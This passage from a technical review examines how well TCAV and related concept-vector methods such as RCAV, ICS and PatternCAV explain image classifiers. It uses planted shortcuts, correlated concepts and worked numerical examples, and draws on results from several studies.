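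They then checked that each network had learned the shortcut. They took images that a network had assigned to other groups, added the planted cue, and counted how many moved to the group $j$ that went with the cue. If $\hat y(x)$ is the prediction for the original image and $\hat y(x^+)$ the prediction after adding the cue, this share estimates

$$P\big(\hat y(x^+) = j \mid \hat y(x) \neq j\big).$$

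Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as relying on the shortcut if the share was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for all three cues and every group. This check is a form of counterfactual edit, so it is more direct than the accuracy tests used for captions and pasted objects.

The concepts for TCAV were the planted cue and six parts of the hand that radiologists look at, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When the researchers tested the cue as a concept, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. It did not falsely indicate reliance on a cue in normal networks. Saliency maps often did, highlighting the tag even when the network did not use it.

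The statistics behind these findings are hard to follow. Adebayo and colleagues compare sets of concept scores using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. They define the test for a named cue as comparing the network's explanation with the ideal one, so a significant difference should be a failure, but they count it as a success. Their reading makes sense if they actually compared the network's explanation with a normal network's.

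They also considered an analyst who doesn't know about the shortcut and tests only the six parts of the hand. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between normal networks and networks that relied on a tag, stripes or blur. Six concepts are too few for this to prove much, but the result is consistent with how TCAV works. It scores each concept separately, and a network that relies on a hospital tag can still respond positively to the wrist. The analyst would therefore miss the shortcut even if every score were correct.

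A user study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, showed the same limit. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. The median ratings for classifiers that relied on a shortcut were as follows.

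| Explanation shown | Not told of shortcuts | Told of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the faulty classifier. Unlike the experiment with captions, this study had people interpret TCAV scores. It therefore supports the claim that the scores are easier to use than saliency maps, but only for people who know what to look for.

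Software that proposes concepts automatically could in principle fill the gap. Adebayo and colleagues tried this with ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses the segments as concepts for TCAV. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) reports a more recent test in support of a rival explanation method. The researchers planted a shortcut at rates from 0% to 100% and checked whether each method's scores for the real concepts changed as the network came to depend on the shortcut instead. TCAV's scores had a correlation with the networks' performance of 0.27 on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and −0.42 on COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes, neither of which was statistically significant. The rival method's correlations were 0.85 and 0.82.

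The evidence against TCAV here is limited. With eleven shortcut rates, a correlation must exceed about 0.6 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. The paper also gives the number of rates as four in one place and eleven in another. Still, a poor result would not be surprising if the researchers used ordinary TCAV scores, which ignore the size of a concept's influence.

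Some researchers look for shortcuts that occur naturally in a dataset. Aslam and colleagues reason that a network trained to predict hair colour on CelebA may learn neckties as a shortcut, so neckties should have a low TCAV score for blond hair. This is a weaker standard than a planted and verified cue, because the researchers have to assume the network learned the correlation that the score is supposed to detect.

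Other studies plant a cue but use the concept vector for a different purpose. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) puts a timestamp on 40% of blond faces and 0.5% of the rest, then examines how precisely a CAV locates the timestamp and how well the CAV can be used to suppress it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares ways of correcting networks with planted cues, including methods that suppress the cue's direction in the activations. If suppression works, the vector captures at least part of the cue, but a TCAV score computed from it could still be wrong.

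### Conditions the successful tests share

In each success, the analyst had already listed the right concept, and the examples separated it from the others. In Elements, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and each pasted object appeared in every scene. In the caption experiment, the word always matched the picture in the zero-noise training data, but shuffling the pixels outside the caption separated the two in the caption examples. When Nicolson and colleagues removed this kind of separation by allowing only triangles to be red, red also scored high for "striped triangles".

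The concepts were also easy to find in the activations. Dogs, tags and stripes stand out in an image, and Nicolson and colleagues used only layers with accurate probes. Blur is an exception. Adding it changed more than 85% of the predictions in question, so the networks must have encoded it in some form. Either the linear probe did not capture that form, or computing the score from the vector lost it.

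The tests share a design, and Been Kim, the first author of the original TCAV paper, also co-wrote the work on pasted objects and on planted shortcuts in X-rays. Elements comes from a separate group, so its results are a more independent check.

In all of these rules, adding the concept raises the class's logit. One of them, "striped triangles", is an AND rule, but none is an OR or XOR rule, for which TCAV scores can mislead even when the concept vectors are perfect.

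## Can the method tell how much one prediction depends on a concept?

The tests so far compared scores for whole classes. A doctor with one scan, or an engineer investigating one mistake, wants to know how much that single prediction depends on a concept. TCAV computes a number for each image, called the conceptual sensitivity, but keeps only its sign. If the sizes of these numbers were accurate, an analyst could rank images by how strongly the concept affects each prediction.

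### Ranking images by the effect of an edit

Pfau and colleagues tested such rankings on two datasets in which they could change one concept without altering the rest of the image. Textured Fashion-MNIST blends textures into small pictures of clothing. The other dataset is a deliberately biased version of CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph node tissue images. Its concept is the 3% change in contrast. The true effect on an image is the difference between the model's output for the edited copy and its output for the original.

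They compared TCAV's sensitivities with their own fixed-step method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), which runs the later layers again after moving the activation a distance $\alpha$ along the CAV:

$$S^{\text{RCAV}}_{C,k,l}(x) = p_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \alpha\, v_C^l\big) - p_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big).$$

Here $p_{l,k}$ is the part of the network that maps activations at layer $l$ to the probability of class $k$, and $\alpha$ is 10. RCAV also uses a stricter significance test to reduce false positives.

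The researchers measured agreement with the true order using Kendall's tau, the share of image pairs that a method orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Guessing gives about 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The last column below converts tau into a share of pairs, assuming no ties.

| Dataset | Method | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textured Fashion-MNIST | TCAV | −0.06 | 47% |
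| Textured Fashion-MNIST | RCAV | 0.31 | 65.5% |
| Biased CAMELYON16 | TCAV | −0.09 | 45.5% |
| Biased CAMELYON16 | RCAV | 0.85 | 92.5% |

Neither TCAV value differs significantly from zero (p = 0.77 for textures and 0.42 for contrast), so TCAV's rankings look no better than random.

The paper's appendix weakens that conclusion. On CAMELYON16, TCAV ordered 45% of pairs correctly at an early layer but 68 to 70% (a tau of about 0.36 to 0.40) at later ones. The −0.09 in the table matches the early layer almost exactly, so it seems to describe TCAV at an unfavourable layer. RCAV still did much better on contrast, but its advantage is smaller than the main result suggests. RCAV's results also depend on the layer. On textures, it worked only at layers 6a and 6b and gave null results at the others.

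### Why the length of the step matters

A finite step and a slope can rank images differently. For example, suppose that in a two-class model, each unit of distance along the CAV raises the logit by 1 for every image. Image A starts at a logit of −5 and image B at 0.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| Slope of the probability | 0.007 | 0.25 |
| Change after a step of 1 | 0.011 | 0.231 |
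| Change after a step of 10 | 0.987 | 0.500 |

The slope of the logit is 1 for both images, so it can't be used to rank them. The slope of the probability is larger for B, but a step of 10 changes the probability more for A, because it moves A from almost certain rejection to almost certain acceptance.

The correct order depends on how far the real edit moves the activation. RCAV gives the correct order if changing the contrast is equivalent to a step of 10, while the slope does if it is equivalent to a step of 1. RCAV also uses the same step length for every image, though a real edit may move some activations further than others. An analyst who has edited images can measure these distances but no longer needs RCAV to find the effect.

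Kendall's tau also measures only how well a method ranks the effects, not how accurately it estimates their size. A method that overestimated every effect tenfold would still have a tau of 1, so even a tau of 0.85 does not show that RCAV's value for a particular image is close to the true change.

### Can one direction carry the concept?

TCAV and RCAV both use the same vector for every image. With original and edited copies of each image, Pfau and colleagues could check whether any single vector would be adequate. For each image $x_i$ and its edited copy $x_i^+$, they took the difference in activation,

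$$\delta_i = f_l(x_i^+) - f_l(x_i).$$

If adding the concept always moves the activation in the same direction, every $\delta_i$ is a multiple of one vector, although the distances can vary. The researchers put the differences into a matrix $D$, one row per image, and applied a singular value decomposition. This finds the closest matrix whose rows all lie along one direction:

$$D \approx \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}.$$

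The vector $v_1$ is the shared direction, and the entries of $\sigma_1 u_1$ show how far each image moves along it. A single direction accounts for all of the total squared length when the differences are (2, 0) and (4, 0), but no more than half when they are (3, 0) and (0, 3).

The rank-one accuracy, which measures how well one direction reproduces the differences, was 24 to 44% for textures and 37 to 84% for contrast. The formula printed in the paper gives the part that the direction does not reproduce. But the paper's interpretation of the numbers as accuracies fits the other results better, since RCAV also ranked images more accurately for contrast than for textures.

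These figures suggest that a better probe would not fully solve the problem for textures, because even the best single direction misses most of the change in activation. The ranking could still be accurate, since much of the missed change may have no effect beyond the later layers. The check counts everything the edit changes inside the network, but the true effect depends only on what reaches the output.

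### Adding up the slope along a path

A different way to estimate the size of an effect is to start from a reference activation, called the baseline, and follow the output along a straight line to the image's own activation. *Best of both worlds* does this by combining CAVs with integrated gradients, a technique that was first used on pixels. For a baseline $a'$, its integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is

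$$\text{ICS} = \big((f_l(x)-a')\cdot v_C^l\big)\int_0^1 \nabla h_{l,k}\big(a' + t\,(f_l(x)-a')\big)\cdot v_C^l \; dt .$$

The first factor measures how much more of the concept the image has than the baseline. The integral is the average slope along the CAV over the whole path. In the paper, $h_{l,k}$ outputs a probability rather than a logit.

Averaging the slope along the path helps when the output has saturated, meaning that it no longer responds to small changes. Suppose an output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the amount of a concept goes from 0 to 0.2, then stays at 1. For an image with an amount of 1, the slope is 0, so TCAV records no sensitivity even though the concept produced the whole output. On the path from 0 to 1, the slope is 5 for the first fifth and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1. Multiplying this by the distance of 1 gives the correct effect. The same calculation gives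 the correct effect in the earlier example with the logit $3a-2a^2$, where the slope at $a=1$ is −1 but the average slope from 0 to 1 is 1.

With two concepts, the result depends on what the baseline removes. For an input that contains both $a$ and $b$, the formulas for AND, OR and XOR give these values for concept $a$:

| Rule | Slope at the input | ICS, baseline without $a$ or $b$ | ICS, baseline without $a$ only |
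|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| XOR | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The baseline that removes both concepts splits the credit equally between them under both AND and OR, so it doesn't distinguish the two rules. The baseline that removes only $a$ gives the exact effect of switching $a$ off for this input.

*Best of both worlds* includes a baseline of this last kind, $a' = f_l(x) - \lambda v_C^l$, which moves backwards along the CAV by an amount that $\lambda$ sets. The integral then simplifies to

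$$\text{ICS} = h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)-\lambda v_C^l\big).$$

This is RCAV with the step taken in the opposite direction, and it has the same weakness. A small $\lambda$ makes every concept seem unimportant, and a large enough one makes every direction seem to matter.

### Two datasets with a known answer

The researchers tested ICS on a network that identifies the orientation of a bar in a noisy picture. The bar's colour was unrelated to its orientation, and changing the colour in copies of the test images changed the output by only 0.0011 on average. The colour could still be read perfectly from the activations, and TCAV gave it a significant score at two of the three layers. In four example images, ICS was close to zero for colour, about 0.5 for orientation when the bar was vertical, and about −0.5 when it was horizontal.

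This is good evidence that ICS can separate a concept the network uses from one it only encodes. Pfau and colleagues provide stronger evidence about ranking images, because here the output depends on orientation in nearly the same way for every bar, so there are only small differences to rank.

They also used the networks trained on objects pasted into scenes. The values below are median differences between a concept's score in a network that needs it and in one that doesn't, measured at the last layer of a ResNet-50. The ideal difference for TCAV is 0.5, which comes from a score of 1 in the network that needs the concept and 0.5 in the one that doesn't. For ICS, a larger difference is better.

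| Concept | TCAV | ICS, step back along the CAV | ICS, black image | ICS, undecided prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Backpack | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Bamboo forest | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Bedroom | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

ICS gives the right direction with all three baselines, while TCAV misses it for three of the four concepts. But the ICS difference for the dog is 15 times larger with one baseline than with another, even though the networks and the concept are the same. An analyst therefore can't conclude from an ICS of 0.05 that a concept is unimportant without knowing what value is typical for that baseline.

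The advantage also disappears in earlier layers. At the earliest layer reported, the 95% interval excluded zero for one of six concepts with ICS and for two with TCAV. The researchers suspect that imprecise CAVs are partly responsible. In the bars experiment, reducing the number of concept examples per dimension from 30 to 0.1 lowered the ICS difference from 45% to 15%. A small ICS can therefore mean either that the prediction depends little on the concept or that the CAV is poor.

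### What the baseline and the sign mean

A baseline should represent the absence of information, but it is hard to find one that does. The network that identifies a bar's orientation assigns a plain black image a 62% probability of being vertical and a plain white image 100%. Along a path from the white image to a vertical bar, there is therefore almost no net change in the output to explain.

The sign of an ICS value also means something different from the sign of a TCAV sensitivity. If the baseline doesn't depend on the CAV, as with a black image, reversing the vector changes the sign of both factors in the formula, so their product stays the same. "Vertical" and "horizontal" therefore have the same ICS if their vectors are opposites. A positive value means that the image's difference from the baseline along this direction raises the output, whether the image has more or less of the concept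 than the baseline, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the concept favours the class.

Shifting an activation also differs from editing an image. The researchers found that they could construct an input that looked identical to the original but whose activation was on the other side of the probe's boundary, so the probe classified the concept differently while the network's prediction stayed the same. This objection applies to any method that relies on shifted activations, including RCAV.

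### Predicting the model's answer

*Best of both worlds* also reports a study in which 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners looked at 40 images and guessed whether a network would label each one "zebra". Their accuracy was 69% without explanations, 65% with class-level concept scores, and 82% with both those scores and ICS values for each image.

This shows that scores for individual images can help people predict a network's behaviour, which class-level scores did not do here. It is weaker evidence about whether the scores identify the right concepts, because ICS contains information about the prediction itself. For one non-zebra image, every concept had an ICS of zero, and a participant could guess the answer from that without knowing which concept mattered. On images that the network labelled incorrectly, participants improved only from 68% with no explanation to 74% with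 the scores, and the difference was not significant.

### Images with the wrong tag

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) presents another version of integrated gradients for concepts. The method starts from a layer of zeros and computes how much each part of the image's activation contributes to the class logit. It keeps the positive contributions and weights them by how strongly each channel responds to the concept. It then adds up only the contributions from places where a map shows the concept in the image.

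The researchers tested the method on five networks trained to recognise zebras, taxis and cucumbers. Depending on the network, 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images had a small coloured tag with the class's initial letter. The researchers then put the wrong tag on 200 test images per class. If accuracy stayed high, the network relied mainly on the object, and if accuracy fell, it relied more on the tag.

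As tags became more common in training, the score for the cucumber object fell along with accuracy, and the score for the taxi tag rose. TCAV gave high scores to both objects and tags in all the networks trained with tags, although the networks' accuracy differed widely. These scores are not necessarily wrong, because a network can respond positively to both cues, but they do not show which cue matters more.

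The comparison may also disadvantage TCAV, because the researchers used the last convolutional layer, where a single CAV may yield only scores of 0 or 1.

One network, trained on images that all had tags, called any image a zebra unless it contained a taxi or cucumber tag. The method correctly gave the zebra tag a score near zero. But it discards negative contributions, so it can't show the actual rule, that the taxi and cucumber tags count against "zebra".

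De Santis and colleagues compare average scores with accuracy for a whole class, so their experiment does not test whether the value for an individual image is correct. Pfau and colleagues do test individual images, using paired edits, and some later benchmarks use edited reviews to test individual predictions.

Researchers have also begun to use RCAV where no edited images or known rules are available. *Why Fake?* (2026), which studies networks that detect deepfakes, uses RCAV scores to choose concepts to add or remove. Its faithfulness test copies the concept values of one input into the activation of another and checks whether the second input's prediction changes to match the first's. A match shows that the copied values carry information the later layers use, but it does not show that a value represents the concept it is labelled with, because the explanation and the test use the same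 decomposition of the activation.

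## Does TCAV give high scores to concepts that are only correlated with the rule?

A TCAV score for red describes the network's response to red only if the vector for red represents only red. Concepts are entangled when their vectors overlap, so that the vector for one also represents the other. If most of the red examples are triangles, a probe trained to detect red may partly detect triangles, and a network that responds only to shape can then seem to respond to colour.

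### How a vector for red picks up triangles

Suppose a layer stores the concepts "red" and "triangle" separately. Each object's activation is $(r,t)$, where $r$ is 1 for red objects and 0 for others, and $t$ is 1 for triangles and 0 for other shapes. The class logit is $t$, so colour has no effect on it and its gradient is $(0,1)$ everywhere. In the examples, every red object is a triangle, and a quarter of the non-red objects are too.

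Subtracting the average activation of the non-red examples from that of the red examples gives

$$(1,\,1) - (0,\,0.25) = (1,\,0.75).$$

This vector has length 1.25, so normalizing it gives the CAV $(0.8, 0.6)$. The CAV's dot product with the gradient is 0.6 for every input, so red gets a TCAV score of 1.

The probe's accuracy does not reveal the mistake. The dot product of the activations and the CAV is 1.4 for red triangles, 0.6 for other triangles and 0 for everything else, so a threshold of 1 separates red from non-red perfectly. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but are not necessary for it.

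Even a weak association is enough to produce a score of 1. If a share $p$ of red objects and a share $q$ of the others are triangles, the difference between the averages is $(1, p-q)$, and the sensitivity is positive whenever $p$ is larger than $q$. With shares of 51% and 49%, the sensitivity is only 0.02, but the score is still 1 because TCAV counts only the sign of the sensitivity. With the shares reversed, the score is 0 and red seems to work against the class. In practice, noise in the vector would often hide such a small difference, and scores from repeated runs would jump between 0 and 1.

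A maximum-margin classifier, which separates the two groups by the widest possible gap, avoids the error on these noise-free points. The red objects are all at $(1,1)$ and the others are at $(0,1)$ or $(0,0)$. The closest points from the two groups are $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, which differ only in colour, so the CAV is $(1,0)$ and the sensitivity is 0.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a maximum-margin probe can use a correlated feature even when the concept's own features separate the groups perfectly. This happens if the correlated feature also separates the points closest to the boundary that the probe would learn from the concept's own features alone.

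For example, suppose the non-red triangles have a redness of −0.5 instead of 0, perhaps because they are a strong blue. The non-red objects closest to the red triangles are now those at $(0,0)$, which also differ from them in shape. The widest gap then runs along $(2,1)$, and the CAV is about $(0.89, 0.45)$. The sensitivity is 0.45 for every input, so red scores 1 again.

If red and triangle always occur together, the only activations are $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Both ways of fitting the vector then give $(0.71, 0.71)$ for red and for triangle. No probe, linear or nonlinear, can separate the two concepts, because their labels are identical.

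### Bars, scenes and faces

Goyal and colleagues tested this with their networks that classify bars as horizontal or vertical. They recoloured each test image, left everything else unchanged, and averaged the change in output to get the causal concept effect of colour. When both colours were equally common in both classes, the effect was zero and TCAV also gave colour no importance. They then made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. With enough training data, the network still ignored colour and the effect stayed at zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

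They repeated the comparison with an object pasted into pictures of bathrooms and showers, and with blonde hair in a network that classifies faces as male or female. They could not control how the face photographs were made, so they estimated the effect using StarGAN, a model that edits images. The first column below gives the share of each class that has the concept.

| Share with the concept | Bars: effect | Bars: TCAV | Scenes: effect | Scenes: TCAV | Faces: effect | Faces: TCAV |
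|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Across datasets, TCAV scores follow the correlation in the data more closely than they follow the networks' behaviour. With shares of 60% and 40%, the scores are almost the same, although the effect ranges from 0 to 0.13. With shares of 99% and 50%, the scores are also nearly identical, although the effect on bars is more than twice the effect on faces. The gap between an effect of 0.58 and a score of 1.00 does not show that TCAV overestimates colour, because the two are on different scales.

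TCAV cannot be relied on to rank networks by how much a concept affects their output. The network trained on bars with 90% matching colours does not use colour, yet it has a score of 1.0. The network trained with 99% matching colours has the same score, and recolouring a bar changes its output by 0.58 on average. This table alone does not reveal the problem, because the three scores within each dataset are still in the same order as the effects.

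Goyal and colleagues don't report null scores for these experiments or explain how they chose the examples for the colour probe. If the examples came from the biased data, they alone could have produced the high scores, as in the constructed case. The network might also have stored colour and orientation along overlapping directions.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin cancer classifier on images without a particular artifact, the view through a microscope lens. Without changing the classifier, they then added the artifact to the images used to test the explanations, varying its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. Two CAV-based importance scores stayed high for the artifact and fluctuated as the correlation changed.

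Rane and colleagues also tested a network that had learned to rely on the microscope artifact but had never seen a timestamp. They added timestamps mostly to images that also had the microscope artifact. They normalised the scores across 18 concepts, so an equal share would be 5.6%. Timestamps received about 9% with one type of CAV and between 0.5% and 11% with the other.

These results show that correlated examples alone can make CAV-based methods give misleading scores, although the scores here are not ordinary TCAV scores. The expected score of zero is also an assumption. A network that has never seen a timestamp can't have learned to rely on one, but adding a timestamp might still change its output by accident.

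### Elements with red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on the balanced version of Elements, where colour and shape are unrelated, and on two versions that link red to triangles. In the partly correlated version, only triangles can be red, but they can also be green or blue. In the fully correlated version, only triangles are red and all triangles are red, so the two concepts always occur together.

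The researchers measured the overlap between CAVs using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In the balanced version, the CAVs for red and triangle had no positive similarity. Their similarity was small but positive in the partly correlated version, and in the fully correlated version it was almost as high as the similarity between CAVs for the same concept from different runs.

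In the partly correlated version, red scored high for "striped triangles", as did stripes and triangle, although the similarity between red and triangle was small. This fits the constructed example, where even a slight tilt towards triangles makes every sensitivity positive.

The concept examples could explain much of the tilt. In the partly correlated version, every object in the "red" images is a red triangle, while the negative examples show mixed objects. The vector could therefore contain both colour and shape, even if the network stored them separately.

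Some concepts overlap even in balanced data. An object can have only one colour, and the vectors for different colours often had negative similarity. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the vector for red also represents "not blue" and "not green". A network that lowers a logit when it detects blue could therefore appear to favour red.

### Does the network really ignore red?

Nicolson and colleagues can call red's high score misleading only if they know that the network doesn't use red. Their evidence is that the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contain striped triangles, out of 5,000 test images in total.

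The result does rule out a network that requires red, provided that some of these images contain only green or blue striped triangles. It doesn't exclude a network that treats red as supporting evidence. Suppose the network gives each object the logit

$$s + t + 0.4\,r - 1.5,$$

where $s$, $t$ and $r$ are 1 for stripes, triangle and red, and it accepts an object if the logit is positive. Striped triangles get 0.9 if they are red and 0.5 if they are not. A plain red triangle gets −0.1, and all other objects in the dataset get −0.5 or less. The network makes no errors, yet red always raises the logit, so a TCAV score of 1 for red would be correct.

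Kumar and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can use a redundant feature even when it could reach 100% accuracy without it, because the extra feature widens the gap between the classes. This happens only if the redundant feature separates the hardest cases. That is less likely in Elements, because red does not help to distinguish green and blue striped triangles from green and blue striped squares. It is therefore plausible that the network ignores red, but the test accuracy doesn't establish it.

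A tester could settle the question by recolouring a blue striped square red and comparing the logits. Under the formula above, the logit would rise from −0.5 to −0.1 and the network would still reject the square, so a tester who checked only the prediction would miss the effect. If the network instead accepted any striped object that was either triangular or red, the edit would change the prediction.

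Red squares never occur in the training data, so the network's response to them might not show how it treats ordinary images. Recolouring a blue striped triangle avoids this problem because the dataset contains triangles of both colours. However, this test would not detect the use of red in a network that uses it only as a substitute for the triangle shape. If neither edit changed the logit, red's high score would be a false positive.

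### Checking the similarities

Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing CAVs with each other before interpreting their scores. They did this for the melanoma classifier, using images labelled as lacking each concept as negative examples. The vectors for regular and irregular blood vessel structures should point in different directions, but their similarity was 0.11, while the vector for regular structures had zero or negative similarity with every other concept. The researchers concluded that the TCAV scores for these concepts could not be interpreted.

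The check can also reveal problems with the examples. In a network trained on ordinary photographs, the vector for "sidewalk" was among the most similar to the vector for "hedge", and many of the hedge photographs showed a path or road.

High similarity between two concepts is a reason to doubt a high TCAV score, but it doesn't show which concept the network uses. Even a small overlap can produce a high score, so low similarity doesn't rule out a misleading one. And analysts can compare only the concepts they thought to include.

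### Choosing examples that break the correlation

A more effective remedy is to make the two groups of examples differ only in the concept. Delzer and Bender advise taking the images with and without a suspected shortcut from the same class. Otherwise, a vector based on how activations change with the shortcut also picks up the features that define the class.

In the constructed example, this means comparing red triangles with triangles of other colours. The difference is $(1,1)-(0,1)=(1,0)$, and the sensitivity to red falls from 0.6 to 0. For the bars, the analyst could compare red vertical bars with green vertical bars. The partly correlated version of Elements contains suitable images, because its triangles come in every colour. The fully correlated version does not, so someone would have to create red squares or blue triangles.

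Balanced examples do not make the concept vectors perpendicular if the network itself represents the concepts along overlapping directions. Suppose turning an object red moves the activation along $(0.8, 0.6)$, even when its shape stays the same. Recolouring the object would then raise the logit by changing the component that the network uses to represent "triangle". Red's positive score would be correct, although red would affect the logit because the network's representations of colour and shape overlap.

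### Forcing the vectors apart

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* fits the vectors for all concepts together and penalises overlap. If the rows of a matrix $C$ are the CAVs, the entries of $CC^\top$ are their cosine similarities. The method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\|CC^\top - I\|^2,$$

where the first term measures how well the vectors fit the concepts, and the second is zero when they are all perpendicular. The weight $\alpha$ controls the balance. If it is too large, the method is likely to produce perpendicular vectors that have little to do with the concepts.

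The researchers tried this on CelebA and on FunnyBirds, a set of generated bird images in which they paired each beak type with a particular tail type 70% of the time. The vectors became almost perpendicular and still separated images with a concept from images without it nearly as well as before. But a mixed vector can also separate the groups well on correlated data, as $(0.8, 0.6)$ does for red, so good separation is only limited evidence that the new vectors are unmixed.

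The test with timestamps planted on faces is more convincing. The researchers also added a white box to 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of the others, then suppressed the timestamp by subtracting activation along its vector. Accuracy on clean images fell significantly when they used the ordinary vector, but the network did well on both clean and timestamped images when they used the perpendicular one. The perpendicular vector therefore interfered less with the other features the network needs.

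The paper does not test TCAV scores, and the red-and-triangle example suggests that they could still be wrong. If half of all objects are red, the difference between averages gives about $(0.8, 0.6)$ for red and $(0.62, 0.78)$ for triangle. Rotating both vectors by the same angle until they are perpendicular moves the red vector to about $(1.00, -0.016)$, which is almost exactly right. But every sensitivity to red is now −0.016, so red's TCAV score falls from 1 to 0. That score would suggest that red works against the class, even though the average sensitivity would correctly suggest that red hardly matters.

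Using the penalty also means assuming that the network represents different concepts in perpendicular directions, which may be false. When two concepts always occur together, their vectors start out identical, and the penalty separates them without any information about which vector should represent which concept.

Another option is to change the network. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes concept whitening, which removes correlations from a network's activations and aligns each concept with its own direction. The new network may be easier to explain, but its explanations do not apply to the original network.

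Rane and colleagues instead keep the network and consider all the concepts together. Their method, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome. It attributed less than 1% of the variation to the microscope artifact in the last two layers of the network trained without it, and less than 1% to the timestamp. In tests on generated images, raising the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6 multiplied the irrelevant concepts' importance by 8 to 12 with a linear probe and by 1.0 to 1.2 with ICON.

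ICON needs labels for the other concepts, and it assigns any variation that concepts share to the one that contributes most. This prevents false positives when one concept is only correlated with another, but it could hide a weaker concept that the network also uses. ICON measures what a layer encodes, so researchers have to infer what the network uses from how the concepts' shares change between layers.

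### Intervening on the concept

Editing the input addresses the correlation directly, but *Cause and Effect* argues that this requires highly controllable data or very accurate generative models. It instead tests whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for a class, where sufficient means that every input with the concept belongs to the class. This test can also mislead on correlated data. If all red objects are triangles, red counts as sufficient for the triangle class, even if the network detects triangles without using colour.

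Goyal and colleagues tested how well a generative model can replace exact edits. They trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, and gave it the colour as a separate input. For the bars with colour shares of 99% and 50%, the true effect was 0.39. The estimate was 0.44 when they generated both images of each pair from the same random code, but 0.04 when they started from a real image and generated only its recoloured copy. The second estimate would lead an analyst to conclude that colour hardly mattered.

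They propose two checks for such a model. Changing the class should have a large effect on the output. Changing a meaningless label should have almost none, and on coloured digits its estimated effect was 0.003. Failing these checks is a reason to reject an estimate, though an estimate that passes may still be wrong.

Removing the concept's direction from the activations cannot replace editing the input if the direction comes from the same probe. In the constructed example, removing $(0.8, 0.6)$ changes a red triangle's activation from $(1,1)$ to $(-0.12, 0.16)$. The logit falls from 1 to 0.16, and an analyst would conclude that the network depended on red. For the other triangles, the logit falls only to 0.64, so the altered network gives red and non-red triangles different logits, although the original gave them the same one.

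In experiments on synthetic data and three text tasks, Kumar and colleagues found that removing a concept destroyed more task information the more strongly the concept was correlated with the task. When the correlation was strong enough, the classifier could only guess. A drop in accuracy after removing a correlated concept is therefore weak evidence that the network used it.

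## How does the way the concept vector is fitted change the score?

The method used to fit a concept vector can change the concept's TCAV score even if the examples, the layer and the network stay the same. In a layer with only two units, a concept can score 0 when the vector comes from a standard probe and 1 when the vector is the difference between the average activations of the concept examples and the comparison examples.

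### Detectors and patterns

Most CAVs come from a linear classifier. Let $a$ be an example's activation and $t$ its label, 1 for concept examples and −1 for negative ones. The number $m = t\,(v\cdot a + b)$ measures how far the example lies on the correct side of the boundary, and it is negative if the probe gets the example wrong. The common probes choose $v$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\text{average loss}(m) + \lambda \|v\|^2,$$

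where the penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. They differ in the loss.

| Probe | Loss for one example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (SVM) | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | Ignores examples that are well on the correct side |
| Logistic regression | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | Counts every example, but the easy ones very little |
| Ridge regression | $(1-m)^2$ | Also penalises examples that are too far on the correct side |

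All three losses reward a vector for telling the two groups apart, so the result is a detector. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, fit the vector the other way round. Instead of predicting the label from the activation, they predict the activation from the label:

$$\min_{h,\,c}\ \sum_i \|a_i - t_i h - c\|^2, \qquad h = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}.$$

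The solution $h$, called PatternCAV, is a pattern vector that describes how each entry of the activation changes with the concept. If the concept is either present or absent, $h$ points along $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, the difference between the average activations of the concept examples and the negative examples.

FastCAV, a method by Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, subtracts the average of all the examples, $\mu_{\text{all}}$, instead. With $n_+$ concept examples and $n_-$ negative ones,

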